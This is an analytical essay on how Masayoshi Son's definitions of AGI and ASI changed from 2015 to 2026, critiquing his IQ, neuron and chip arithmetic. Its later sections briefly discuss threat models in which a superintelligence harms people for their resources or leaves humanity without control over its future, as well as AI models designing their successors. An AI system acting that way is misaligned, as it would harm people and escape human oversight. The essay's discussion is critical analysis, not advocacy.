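# Masayoshi Son's definitions of AGI and ASI, and his claim that AI will be ten thousand times smarter than humans

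## Son's first version: a computer with an IQ of 10,000 (2015 to 2017)

Masayoshi Son is the founder, chairman and chief executive of SoftBank Group, a Japanese investment company based in Tokyo. He started it in 1981 to distribute packaged software for personal computers, and SoftBank Group's *Who We Are* (2026) describes its later moves into the internet, broadband, mobile phones and AI. Son dates his interest in thinking machines to January 1975. In SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo*, he recalls seeing a magazine picture of a computer chip at 17 and crying because he felt humanity was beginning to create something more intelligent than itself.

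SoftBank's two most important AI holdings are Arm and OpenAI, so when Son forecasts how intelligent machines will become, he is also making the case for SoftBank's investments. SoftBank owns about 86% of Arm, the British chip designer, according to EconoTimes' *Hunterbrook Shorts Arm Over SoftBank Revenue and R&D Costs* (2026). It has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for a stake of about 13%, and made the last payment on 1 October 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). Kageyama (2026), in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, notes that analysts find the group's results hard to predict because the fortunes of companies like these tend to be volatile.

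Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, though authors differ on how well it must do it. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Son now claims that ASI will be ten thousand times smarter than a human. *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024) uses that figure in its headline. When an interviewer asked him about the figure in October 2026, he answered that a thousand times, at least, was beyond doubt, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese account, *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*.

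The number ten thousand is older than the claim. In 2015 it was an IQ score.

### The slides and the speeches

SoftBank's November 2015 slides include a curve of IQ scores that puts the average person at 100, Albert Einstein at 190, Leonardo da Vinci at 205 and AI at 10,000. The slides also compare the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do a chip's calculating) on a single chip with the number of cells in the human brain, which Son puts at 30 billion. They give 3 billion transistors for 2010, 30 billion for 2018 and 3 quadrillion for 2040. By this count, a chip would match the brain in 2018 and have 100,000 times as many transistors as the brain has cells by 2040.

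Son had made the same argument a month earlier in Tokyo, at an event for French and Japanese technology projects. Ubergizmo (2015) reported that he estimated machines would, within 30 years, have hardware a million times more powerful than the brain and an IQ above 10,000, compared with 100 for the average person and around 200 for someone like Leonardo or Einstein.

He took the idea to a much larger audience in February 2017, at Mobile World Congress, the phone industry's yearly trade show in Barcelona. The Japan Times reported that he now predicted an IQ of 10,000 for a single computer chip, which might be in a shoe. "We will be less than our shoes," Son told the hall. "And we are stepping on them." Futurism's *Son's Predictions* has the fullest quotations from the speech, including his proposed name for such a machine, "superintelligence". In October, at an investment conference in Riyadh,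 he repeated the figure and defined the singularity as the "crossing point" at which computer intelligence surpasses the human brain. IBTimes UK's *SoftBank wants to kick-start 'singularity', create AI with IQ of 10,000* gives his date for it as 2047.

That date is hard to reconcile with the rest of his forecast. If machines pass the human level in 2047 and also reach an IQ of 10,000 within the same thirty years, they must go from human level to far beyond it almost at once. If they improve gradually, they must pass the human level well before 2047. Son did not separate the two events in these years, but he later did so with the terms AGI and ASI.

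### What the score would mean

An IQ test does not measure intelligence the way a balance measures weight. Psychologists give the test to a large sample of people, rank the results, and convert each person's place in the ranking into a score on a bell curve. By convention they set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average, at 15. The formula is

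IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which someone stands above the average. A person who does better than about 84% of people has a z of 1 and an IQ of 115. Doing better than about 98% gives a z of 2 and an IQ of 130.

An IQ score expresses a person's rank among other people, and no human population is large enough for a score of 10,000 to correspond to a rank. The formula gives z = (10,000 − 100) / 15 = 660, or 660 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, the highest scorer among 8 billion people would be only about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of about 195. Leonardo's 205 is already higher than that. It corresponds to a z of 7, or roughly one person in 780 billion, several times the number of people who have ever lived. (The 205 is a guess, since Leonardo died in 1519, nearly four centuries before anyone devised an intelligence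 test.) At 660 standard deviations, the expected fraction of people is a decimal point followed by more than 94,000 zeros.

The score could still mean "a hundred times as intelligent as average" only if IQ were a ratio scale, which has a true zero and equal units. Weight is measured on a ratio scale, so ten kilograms is twice five kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds. Celsius is not a ratio scale because its zero is just the point where water freezes, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. An IQ of 0 is not a true zero either. It would mean 6.7 standard deviations below average, which is very low but is not an absence of intelligence.

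The ratio between two IQ scores depends on how the scale is set, so it does not measure how many times more intelligent one person or machine is than another. If psychologists had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, as some school examinations do, a person with an IQ of 200 would score about 1,167, or 2.3 times the average instead of twice. Son's machine would score 66,500, or 133 times the average instead of 100 times, without being any more intelligent. IQ points may also not be equal units. The scores come from ranks, and nobody has shown that the step from 100 to 115 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 130 to 145.

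IQ was originally a ratio. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 200. Even then, a doubled score meant a doubled mental age, not doubled intelligence. By that definition, a ten-year-old with an IQ of 10,000 would perform like a typical thousand-year-old.

*Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017), published in *Fortune*, also gets the multiple wrong. It gives the computer's IQ as "1,000 times the average human", but 10,000 divided by 100 is 100. An hour and a half later, the same website ran Reuters' *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM's Internet of Things Business* (2017), which correctly gives the two scores as 10,000 for the artificial brain and 100 for the average person. The multiple also depends on the baseline, and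 the same machine's IQ is only 49 times the score the slides give Leonardo. These ratios mean little on an IQ scale, but they are relevant because the number 10,000 reappeared in Son's later claim of ten thousand times human intelligence, a multiple one hundred times larger than the one his IQ scores give.

Son may not have intended the figure to be precise. He was speaking to phone executives and investors, and IQ is probably the only measure of intelligence that everyone in such an audience knows. Taken figuratively, an IQ of 10,000 means intelligence far outside the human range. His remarks in Barcelona suggest this reading, since Total Telecom reported that he described such an IQ as "beyond average people's comprehension". In Riyadh he also said that in thirty years "at least some humans will have a better imagination than them", which would be odd if he meant that machines would be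 a hundred times as intelligent in every respect.

I think this is the better reading of the IQ curve, and it has a cost.

Son used this picture to justify the price he paid for ARM, although it doesn't imply any particular amount. "This is why I spent $32 billion to acquire ARM," he told the Barcelona audience, according to Reuters.

### Transistors and brain cells

Son's IQ score rests on a count of parts that he had been making for a long time. In 2010, for SoftBank's thirtieth anniversary, he presented shareholders with a plan that looked 30 and then 300 years ahead. SoftBank Group's *SoftBank's Next 30-Year Vision* contains no IQ figure, but it describes a "brain computer", which Son in June 2026 called "precisely what is now called ASI" (Son (2026), in *CEO Message*). An ordinary computer calculates only when someone has programmed it. The brain computer would gather data by itself,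 which Son equates with knowledge, and write its own algorithms, which he equates with wisdom. This definition distinguishes a brain computer from other machines by how it learns and doesn't specify how intelligent it must be.

In 2010, Son based his numbers on a comparison between transistors and brain cells. A transistor is either on or off, he reasoned, and brain cells work by "exactly the same mechanism". He put the human cerebrum at about 30 billion cells and predicted that a chip would have more transistors than that in 2018, and 100,000 times that number by 2040. He added that he had done the same calculation twenty years before and got the same answer. He was also already listing shoes among the everyday things that would contain chips. His 2015 slides repeat the calculation and show the IQ curve beside it.

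Son's forecast has transistor counts growing faster after 2018. They would double about every 2.4 years to go from 3 billion in 2010 to 30 billion in 2018, then every 1.3 years to reach 3 quadrillion in 2040. At the earlier pace, a chip in 2040 would have about 17 trillion transistors, some 560 times Son's figure for the brain. The forecast for 2018 held up much better, as large chips passed 30 billion transistors at roughly that time. Nvidia's V100 processor had about 21 billion in 2017, and its A100 had about 54 billion in 2020.

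His figure for the brain is less secure. Futurism objected at the time that 30 billion is far below the usual estimate of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain, which comes from a count that Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues published in 2009. They found only about 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that does most of what people call thinking. Son was referring to the cerebrum in his 2010 text, so his number is too high for the cortex and much too low for the whole brain. He replied in Barcelona that it doesn't matter, because the number of neurons stays the same for thousands of years while the chip improves a million-fold in thirty. On his premises he is right, because the chip would overtake the brain only two to four years later with 86 billion neurons instead of 30 billion.

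The choice to compare transistors with neurons does matter. A neuron either fires or doesn't, but first it adds up signals from thousands of other neurons, through connections (synapses) that differ in strength and change as the brain learns. A transistor in a digital chip does nothing comparable. If transistors are matched to synapses instead, of which the brain has roughly 100 trillion or more, the chip's count passes the brain's about 15 to 28 years later, depending on which of the two growth rates is used. But counting parts also ignores the chip's advantage in speed, since a transistor can switch billions of times a second and a neuron fires at most hundreds of times.

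Counting parts doesn't rank minds even among animals, either. The African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but most of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. A chip also has the same number of transistors whether it is running a payroll or a chess program that beats the world champion. Together with speed and memory, the number of transistors limits how much calculation a machine can do, and so which programs are practical to run. Much of AI's later progress came from more computing power, but it came through programs that learned to use that power, and no one could have predicted from the transistor count alone how capable those programs would be.

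Son seems to have known this. Ubergizmo reported in 2015 that he accepted that computing power does not translate linearly into intelligence and expected software to evolve alongside the hardware. He predicted that the hardware would grow a million-fold and IQ a hundred-fold, to 10,000, but the reports of his speeches contain no rule for deriving the second figure from the first.

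## Ten times, ten thousand times and the goldfish (2023 and 2025)

By SoftBank's annual shareholder meeting on 21 June 2023, Son was using ten thousand as a multiple of human intelligence instead of an IQ score. Business Insider's *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son thinks his firm will 'rule the world'* describes a slide at the meeting which said that AI would "supercharge" human ability 10,000-fold, not replace it. Son's spoken claim was much larger. In the company's Japanese transcript, SoftBank Group's *第43回定時株主総会* (2023), he predicts that AI will reach at least ten thousand times the summed wisdom of all humanity within decades, not centuries. The English annual report, SoftBank Group (2023), also gives the figure as "at least 10,000 times the sum of human intelligence".

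On the slide, people end up with the extra ability, but in the speech the AI has it. The spoken version better reflects what Son meant, since the company repeated it in its annual report and it fits the rest of what he told the meeting. When a shareholder raised the film *Terminator*, Son answered that AI should not remain a mere tool, because a few bad people would misuse it, and that it should have enough reason to restrain itself.

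He reached the figure through a short history of computing. Computers first calculated, then stored information, then searched it. With ChatGPT they had begun to infer, and next they would create. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, and Son expected AI to come first in every subject within a few years. Because no one person has all human knowledge and the insight to use it, he thought the debate over whether AI could beat the best human would last only a few more years, and that AI would keep improving after that.

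Son relied on chips for the last step, from the best human to ten thousand times everyone. He told shareholders that he had extended Arm's roadmap and that it led to roughly that level, but he did not show the calculation. It can be reconstructed from his older forecast that a chip in 2040 would have 100,000 times as many transistors as the brain has cells. Ten thousand times 8 billion people is 80 trillion brains, which would take 800 million such chips. Arm's customers had already shipped 258 billion chips and Son expected the total to pass a trillion, so the number is achievable on his premises. If transistor counts grow at their earlier, slower pace, it would take about 140 billion of the most advanced chips. That would be much harder to reach, because many of the trillion chips he had in mind would go into thermometers and light bulbs.

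Another slide showed human evolution as a line that stays flat until the industrial revolution, rises slowly to the present and then turns almost vertical. Shin (2023), in *Billionaire VC Masayoshi Son says ChatGPT moves him to tears*, quotes its caption, "A.I.: Birth of Superhuman". SoftBank marked the curve "illustrative", and readers could not calculate a multiple from it.

### Two grades of machine

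Son split the forecast into AGI and ASI four months later, on 4 October 2023, in his keynote at SoftBank World, the group's yearly event for business customers. The fullest account is in a Tokyo school newsletter, Kita City's *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）* (2024). He began with a picture of a goldfish and asked whether anyone could teach it what "abc" means. He said a goldfish would find that hard because the strength of an intelligence depends on two factors: hardware, which is the number of neurons, and software, which is the learning that trains whatever the hardware allows. AI has the same two factors, with chips in place of neurons, and training and inference (running the trained model to get answers) in place of learning.

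He then asked who in the hall knew what AGI was, and when few hands went up, he said this was alarming. He defined AGI as ten times the summed wisdom of humanity and said it would arrive within ten years. ASI, at ten thousand times that sum, would follow ten years later. Reuters reported both multiples and both dates, and AP quoted him saying that AGI "will surpass the total intelligence of humankind by 10 times in 10 years." Going from ten to ten thousand is a thousandfold increase in a decade, so Son was assuming that machine intelligence would double about once a year.

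Son gave a second description of AGI in the same speech. He said AI already beat people at chess and shogi, and AGI would be the point at which it overtook them in nearly every field. This standard is much easier to meet. A machine slightly better than the best chemist at chemistry and the best lawyer at law would meet it, even if it were not ten times as intelligent as everyone together.

The difference affects how bold his forecast was. According to Reuters, Son told the audience he thought he was the only person who believed AGI would come within a decade. He may have been nearly alone if AGI means ten times humanity's combined intelligence, but he was not alone if it means overtaking individual people. Fortune's *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023) mentions Elon Musk's warning that AI could be "vastly smarter" than any human as early as 2025.

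SoftBank did not adopt Son's multiples. Two months after the keynote, the company's *How AGI Differs from Traditional AI* (2023) explained AGI to customers as "human-like, general-purpose intelligence" that can learn, decide and handle many kinds of task. It defined ASI as AI that surpasses people at every task. By those definitions, a machine ten times as intelligent as all of humanity would already be ASI.

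### Counting the neurons

Son used animals to explain how the two grades differ. He compared a tenfold gap to the one between a human and a monkey, and a ten-thousandfold gap to the one between a human and a goldfish, because a goldfish has about one ten-thousandth of our neurons. He concluded that within twenty years AI would be as far above people as people are above goldfish.

Son gave shareholders the "ten thousand times" figure in June, before he made the goldfish comparison, and based it on Arm's chips. The goldfish therefore seems to be an illustration that happened to fit the figure rather than its source.

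It fits fairly well. Most of the counts below come from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, who dissolve brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and count the neurons in a sample. The chimpanzee figure is an estimate based on the pattern in other primates, and the zebrafish figure is rougher.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Human count divided by the animal's |
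|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 1 |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | 3 |
| Baboon | 11 billion | 8 |
| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | 13 |
| Marmoset | 0.6 billion | about 135 |
| Zebrafish (adult) | about 10 million | about 8,600 |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 0.3 |

"Ten times" is about right for a baboon or a macaque but wrong for a marmoset, which is also a monkey. The zebrafish stands in here for the goldfish, a relative with no comparably well-known neuron count. A goldfish has a considerably larger brain and presumably more neurons, so the true human-to-goldfish ratio may be a few thousand, though Son's figure is still reasonable for a speech.

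Neuron counts may not measure intelligence. They put fish, monkeys, chimpanzees and humans in the order most people would expect, but they rank elephants above humans. Counting only neurons in the cerebral cortex corrects this, because the elephant has about 5.6 billion there, roughly a third of our number. But the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has some 37 billion, more than twice as many as we do. Some animals with small brains also do better than their neuron counts would suggest. Ravens have about a third as many neurons as a macaque, yet they have matched great apes in some tests of planning. Honeybees, with about a million neurons, can learn to pick whichever of two patterns is the same as one they have just seen.

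Even a perfect ranking would not give Son his multiple. Neuron counts, unlike IQ scores, form a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that one brain has ten thousand times as many neurons as another. But calling a person ten thousand times as intelligent as a goldfish assumes that intelligence rises in direct proportion to the neuron count. If it rose with the square root of the count, the person would be a hundred times as intelligent, and if it rose with the square, a hundred million times. Nobody has a measure of intelligence across species that could decide between these.

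Son's own two factors have the same problem, because a neuron count leaves out the software. People living 20,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but no writing or algebra. A modern engineer differs from them mostly in learning, including what earlier generations learned and passed on.

His opening example still holds up fairly well. No amount of teaching will get a goldfish to read, and it is reasonable to conclude that a brain's hardware limits what it can learn. Goldfish can learn more than the speech suggests. Japanese researchers reported in 2013 that they had trained some to tell Bach from Stravinsky, but telling two sounds apart is far from knowing what music is. The comparison would be apt if a mind far above ours had concepts we could not learn however patiently it taught us, which is possible whether or not the figure of ten thousand is right.

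### One fish and eight billion people

Son's goldfish comparison would be flawed even with better neuron counts, because his ratio compares one human with one goldfish, while his 2023 definitions compare AI with all of humanity combined.

With 8 billion people, ten times humanity's combined intelligence is 80 billion times one person's. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so a person next to Son's AGI would be like an animal with about one neuron next to a human. The roundworm that biologists study for its simple nervous system has 302 neurons. Son had compared the gap between a person and AGI to the one between a monkey and a human. Next to his ASI, a person would be like an animal with a thousandth of a neuron.

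One could save the analogy by letting the goldfish stand for all of humanity, treated as a single mind. The ratio of ten thousand would then hold by definition, but the goldfish's neurons would no longer support it, because they don't show how eight billion minds combine. It is also unclear how to add minds up. Two people who know the same theorem do not know twice as much as one of them, and a thousand average chess players voting on each move do not play a thousand times as well as one. Son seems to have meant a literal sum, because at the June meeting he used the word "sigma", the mathematical sign for adding up a series. He later stopped using humanity's total as the baseline, and by June 2024 Quartz was reporting his AGI as one to ten times smarter than humans.

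### The other goldfish

Many English-language readers saw the goldfish used to mean something else. In the same keynote, Son told companies to use AI or fall behind, and asked, "Do you want to be a goldfish?" Business Insider's *Softbank chief says that those who don't adopt AI are 'goldfish'* (2023) describes the slide behind him, which showed a fish in a bowl, and treats the fish as a symbol of people who refuse to adopt AI. Fortune adds that he thought such people would become like apes in intellect compared with those who embraced it.

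Son's two uses of the goldfish comparison are hard to reconcile. As an illustration of ASI, it makes everyone a goldfish, including Son and every customer who takes his advice, but as a warning to business, it implies that people can avoid being goldfish by adopting AI. The two uses are compatible only if people who use the machine share in its intelligence, so that the wide gap opens between users and non-users. This reading is close to the June slide about multiplying human ability and matches his remark, which Nordot reported, that AI is "our friend and partner". But it assumes that people will go on directing a mind as far above theirs as theirs is above a goldfish's, although goldfish do not direct their owners.

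### A scale without multiples

Other writers on superintelligence have also ranked animals and people by intelligence, but for a different purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, argued in a 2008 essay that people wrongly picture the "village idiot" and Einstein as opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. On a scale that covers all possible minds, he wrote, the two are at almost the same point. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, drew such a scale in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, then shows the village idiot and Einstein nearly side by side, and continues far beyond them.

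Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky puts units on the line. They argue that the differences between people look enormous to us but are small on the whole scale. They conclude that a machine may spend years at the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee without impressing anyone. It could then pass from the level of the least intelligent person to that of the most intelligent in a short time, because the distance is short, and they see no reason for it to stop there.

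Son made a similar point with his 2015 IQ curve, which put Einstein 90 points above the average person and AI 9,900 points above. The goldfish comparison doesn't, because it leaves out differences between people. Neuron counts would be a poor guide to those differences anyway, since Einstein's brain weighed about 1,230 grams, somewhat less than the average for a man. Yudkowsky and Bostrom also don't need the assumption Son needs most, that "ten thousand times as intelligent" means something. Their argument requires only that the human range be narrow and that minds above it be possible.

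The two views also suggest different timetables. Son allowed a decade between his AGI and his ASI, with steady yearly doubling. If Yudkowsky is right about how narrow the human range is, even steady progress would look like a sudden jump. People who wait for AI to match an average person before preparing for smarter AI would have little time left.

### "We become fish"

Son returned to the goldfish comparison on 5 December 2025, when he met the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, in Seoul. AFP's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025) reports that he told Lee the difference between a human brain and a goldfish's is 10,000 times, but that in future "we will become fish, they (the AI) become like humans". Financial News' *Masayoshi Son* (2025) reports that he defined ASI as intelligence 10,000 times greater than the human brain.

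The comparison finally matches the definition because it uses one brain as the baseline. Son had also simplified his theory. In 2023 he had said that intelligence depended on both hardware and learning, but in Seoul, according to Financial News, he said the gap was "not a matter of training or experience, but a fundamental change in hardware itself." That explanation fits the goldfish, which is limited by its brain, but it is strange for AI, which owes so much of its ability to training.

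He then told Lee that such a mind would treat people the way people treat their pets. "We try to make them happy", he said, and "we try to live in peace with them". He said that people don't need to eat their pets, and that ASI would not need to eat people because it "does not eat protein". Lee laughed and said he was now "a bit concerned".

The remark about protein was probably a joke, but it was the only reason Son gave in that exchange for not worrying, and it removes only one motive for harm. People have wiped out many animals they didn't want to eat, by clearing forests for farmland or damming rivers. An ASI would need electricity, land, metals and cooling for its machines, all of which people also use. Yudkowsky argued in the same 2008 essay that an AI could harm people without hating them if it had another use for the matter they are made of.

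Son's comparison also takes for granted that ASI will be fond of people, as people are of their pets. That fondness has little to do with being cleverer than the pets. It probably comes from the many years humans spend raising helpless young, which made them ready to care for small dependent creatures, and a machine has no such history. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, we can't tell whether ASI will like people from the fact that it is ten thousand times as intelligent as they are. One can dispute the thesis in its general form. Developers train today's models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, so the first superintelligent systems may well start out with something like human concerns. But in that case the reason for reassurance is the training, which Son had just set aside in favour of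 hardware.

Pet goldfish are also an unrepresentative example, because people treat them better than wild fish. By common estimates, people catch more than a trillion wild fish every year. But owners still decide where a pet goldfish lives and whether it breeds, and breeders have given some varieties bulging eyes that leave them half blind because buyers like the look. An ASI could treat people as kindly as people treat goldfish and still leave them with no control over their future.

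Lee's worry was closer to this than to a fear of being eaten. He asked whether ASI could win the Nobel Prize in Literature, which the South Korean novelist Han Kang had won the year before, and said he did not think that would be desirable. Son replied, "I think it will," but did not address whether it would be desirable.

Son had given a more serious answer in 2023. He told the shareholder who asked about *Terminator* that the risk was real, and that it called for regulation and for building reason into the machines as well as intelligence. He said he had been filing patents on an "emotion engine" since he worked on Pepper, SoftBank's humanoid robot. SoftBank Group's *Message from Chairman & CEO*, his current statement to investors, likewise holds that ASI "must" operate in harmony with human reason and morality, which places a demand on whoever builds it. In Seoul, he described the same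 harmony as something that would simply happen, as it does between a kind owner and a fish.

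## From all of humanity to one genius: the definitions of 2024 to 2026

Son lowered his definitions of both AGI and ASI on 21 June 2024, when he addressed SoftBank's annual shareholder meeting and signed his message for the company's annual report. In the message, he describes AGI as AI that can learn and solve a wide range of problems on its own, and says it "will only be as great as any human genius". At the meeting, he said AGI would be one to ten times as smart as humans and expected it in three to five years, according to Newsio's *SoftBank CEO says AI that is 10,000 times smarter than humans* (2024). Eight months earlier, he had defined AGI as ten times as intelligent as all of humanity combined.

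In his message, Son still describes ASI as ten thousand times more intelligent than humans, and he expects it in about ten years. He is less clear about which humans he means. Elsewhere he writes "human wisdom", which could mean one person's or everyone's, while Newsio reports that he told shareholders ASI would be 10,000 times smarter than any human genius. The shareholder version fits best with an AGI that equals one genius. The change from eight billion people to one matters much more than whether that one person is a genius or average.

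He also distinguished the two grades by their effects on society. AGI would leave ways of life and society's rules much as they are, provided it works within human norms, while ASI would overturn all conventional wisdom. This distinction is more useful than the multiples because anyone can see whether a society has changed. But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the message, in which Son says geniuses such as Leonardo and Einstein drove human progress and expects AGI to speed that progress up. Leonardo was one man who lived to 67, whereas an AGI of the same ability could run as a million copies, day and night, and share what each copy learned. A country that could hire such copies by the hour would probably have to rethink its schools and wages, even if none were cleverer than Einstein.

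### A network of AGIs

In 2023 Son had justified his multiple first with chips and then with goldfish. In 2024 he explained how ASI would arise. In the written version, AGI models form a network and stimulate one another, so that all of them evolve faster. At the meeting he compared the models to neurons in a brain, but Quartz and Newsio both report that he was linking ASI models, which would make ASI a component of the network instead of its result. The written version is easier to follow because it at least explains where ASI comes from.

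A network can have abilities that its parts lack, as when billions of neurons together understand a sentence that no single neuron could. But an AGI would already be a complete mind, so the closer precedent is people working together in laboratories and companies, which Bostrom treats as a step towards what he calls collective superintelligence. Groups have done things no individual could, such as landing on the Moon. They also lose time explaining things to each other, and AGIs might lose much less.

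Son does not describe how this stimulation would work. One AGI might plausibly propose a proof or a design, a second look for mistakes and a third build on what survives. Developers could then train the next models on the surviving work, and those better models would repeat the process. Something like this has worked in a narrow field. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, so each improvement gave it a stronger opponent to learn from. Within three days it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier.

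The rules of Go determine who won, but AGIs working on a cancer drug would have to run experiments to find out whether they were right, and that takes time. If they relied on each other's judgement instead, they could agree on a mistake, especially if they had all learned from the same data.

Nothing in the mechanism leads to ten thousand, either. The size of the gain depends on how ability grows with the number of AGIs, and Son gives no rule for that. Suppose each AGI equals one human genius:

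- If the network's ability is the sum of its members' abilities, it takes 10,000 AGIs.
- If ability grows with the number of pairs that can talk to each other, n(n − 1)/2, it takes only 142, because 142 AGIs form 10,011 pairs.
- If ability grows with the square root of the number, because members duplicate each other's work, it takes 100 million.

Any of these could be called a network of AGIs. The network might grow without limit, or it might stop improving at fifty times human ability because experiments could not keep up.

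Son predicted AGI, at one to ten times human intelligence, in three to five years, and ASI, at ten thousand times, in ten. Intelligence would have to double roughly every four to eight months to get from one to the other. His 2023 dates implied doubling about once a year. One would expect a faster rate if machines help to improve each other, but Son did not present the rate as a calculation.

### Strokes and car accidents

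Son's examples in the 2024 message are personal. His father had died of cancer the year before, and his mother had suffered a stroke. He thinks AGI may not find a cure for such diseases because it only replaces human intelligence, but he is sure ASI could.

Human intelligence has a better record than this suggests. In the early 1960s, fewer than one in ten children with the most common childhood leukaemia survived five years. Today about nine in ten do in rich countries. Ordinary researchers achieved that over decades, largely by testing combinations of drugs. A million AGIs as good as the best of those researchers might find many more treatments without being superhuman. ASI would also still face some of the delay, because a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years unless researchers find an earlier sign that predicts it.

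In his other example, Son asks why anyone should settle for AI that only replaces human drivers when ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. Such accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so if deaths fell in the same proportion, about 120 people would die each year.

For intelligence to carry over to accidents in this way, nearly every accident would have to be one that intelligence can prevent. Let s be the share of accidents that a better driver could avoid, and let k be the factor by which the machine reduces them. The share of accidents left over is

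(1 − s) + s/k

American crash investigators have traced the last failure before a crash to the driver in about 94% of cases. With s at 0.94 and k at 10,000, about 6% of accidents remain. To cut accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's number, s must be practically 1. The machine would have to deal with burst tyres and black ice too, and people would have to give up driving almost entirely. If they still did 1% of today's driving and crashed as often per mile as they do now, accidents could not fall below a hundredth of today's number.

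A good driver can prevent some of the remaining 6% by slowing down before the ice, and an ASI might redesign the roads. But however intelligent the driver is, a car going 50 kilometres an hour on a dry road needs about 12 metres to stop once the brakes are applied.

Results can also improve by far more than intelligence does. Smallpox killed perhaps two million people a year in the late 1960s, and the last natural infection was in 1977. The vaccinators who ended it were no smarter than the previous generation, but they had a good vaccine, money and a plan for finding every outbreak. An AI ten thousand times smarter than humans could therefore reduce accidents by a tenth or eliminate them, depending on what causes them.

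### From 80 billion people to ten thousand

To illustrate the change of baseline, we can assume that intelligence adds up across people, so that all of humanity has 8 billion times the intelligence of one average person. Son did not claim this in 2024, although his 2023 talk of a sum implied it. On this assumption, the AGI of 2023 equals 80 billion people and the ASI of 2024 equals 10,000, which makes his new superintelligence 8 million times less intelligent than his old AGI.

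Even if the unit is a genius, ten thousand of them would fall short of humanity's total unless each counted for 800,000 average people. To match the old AGI, each would have to count for 8 million.

The calculation also shows that Son's claim depends on intelligence not being additive. The world has several million researchers, and they have not cured cancer. An ASI equal to only 10,000 people would be a modest addition to their number. He must mean that one mind of that power could have ideas that no number of ordinary minds would reach together. His goldfish comparison illustrates this well, since ten thousand goldfish together still could not read.

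Not all of SoftBank's managers adopted the new baseline. On 3 October 2024, Junichi Miyakawa, president of the group's Japanese telecoms company SoftBank Corp., told business customers that AGI would be 10 times the intelligence of humanity and ASI 10,000 times, according to SoftBank's *AI Will Drive Value Creation* (2024). He was speaking at SoftBank World, where Son had announced the same multiples a year earlier. Son gave another keynote there in 2024, available on video as SoftBank Group's *Masayoshi Son's Keynote in SoftBank World 2024* (2024).

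Miyakawa also said that AI might already have passed human intelligence, though he still placed AGI a few years off. The two statements are consistent if he was comparing AI with one person in the first and with all of humanity in the second. He added that at this speed people would no longer be able to measure AI with known methods such as IQ tests. This is a fair point about the company's forecast, which began as an IQ of 10,000. It leaves open how anyone would tell that a machine had reached ten times humanity's intelligence, or ten thousand times.

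At the end of the same month, Son gave CNN's Richard Quest an even simpler version. In a translated transcript from Wallstreetcn, he equates AGI with the human brain, asks whether superintelligence should mean ten or a hundred times that, and then defines it as ten thousand times the human brain, by 2035.

| Statement | AGI, if intelligence adds up | ASI, if intelligence adds up |
|---|---|---|
| Son, October 2023 | 80 billion people | 80 trillion people |
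| Son, June 2024 | 1 to 10 people | 10,000 people |
| Miyakawa, early October 2024 | 80 billion people | 80 trillion people |
| Son, late October 2024 | 1 person | 10,000 people |

In the CNN interview, Son also said ASI would require 200 million chips, $9 trillion and 400 gigawatts of power, which is not far below the average electricity use of the United States. Dividing by ten thousand gives 20,000 chips and 40 megawatts for each human brain's worth of intelligence, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. If an AGI needed only a hundred chips, the same hardware could run two million AGIs. So Son's hardware estimate doesn't support the figure of ten thousand any more than his network does.

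### "Guided by wisdom"

Son described ASI differently in a CNBC interview, which the Miami Herald places in Paris on 1 June 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its engineers had told him that one AI model was designing a future one. According to Quartz (2026), Son said that once models generate their own successors, the result will be "exponentially smarter than all of us", and he called that superintelligence.

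This mechanism differs from the one he gave in 2024, in which networked AGIs improve each other side by side. Here each model builds the next, and people drop out because they are no longer clever enough to help. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. According to Quartz, Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, defines it as a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The company said it had not yet built one, although Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. OpenAI would not discuss unreleased models. It pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose early versions had helped debug its own training, which is substantial help but less than designing a successor alone.

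"Exponentially" describes how something grows, not how large it is. A mind that improves by 1% a year is growing exponentially. iFeng's *"超级智能"两年内到来* (2026) and Griffin's *AI is designing OpenAI's next AI model* (2026) both mention ten thousand times in their reports of the interview, but as Son's description from 2024.

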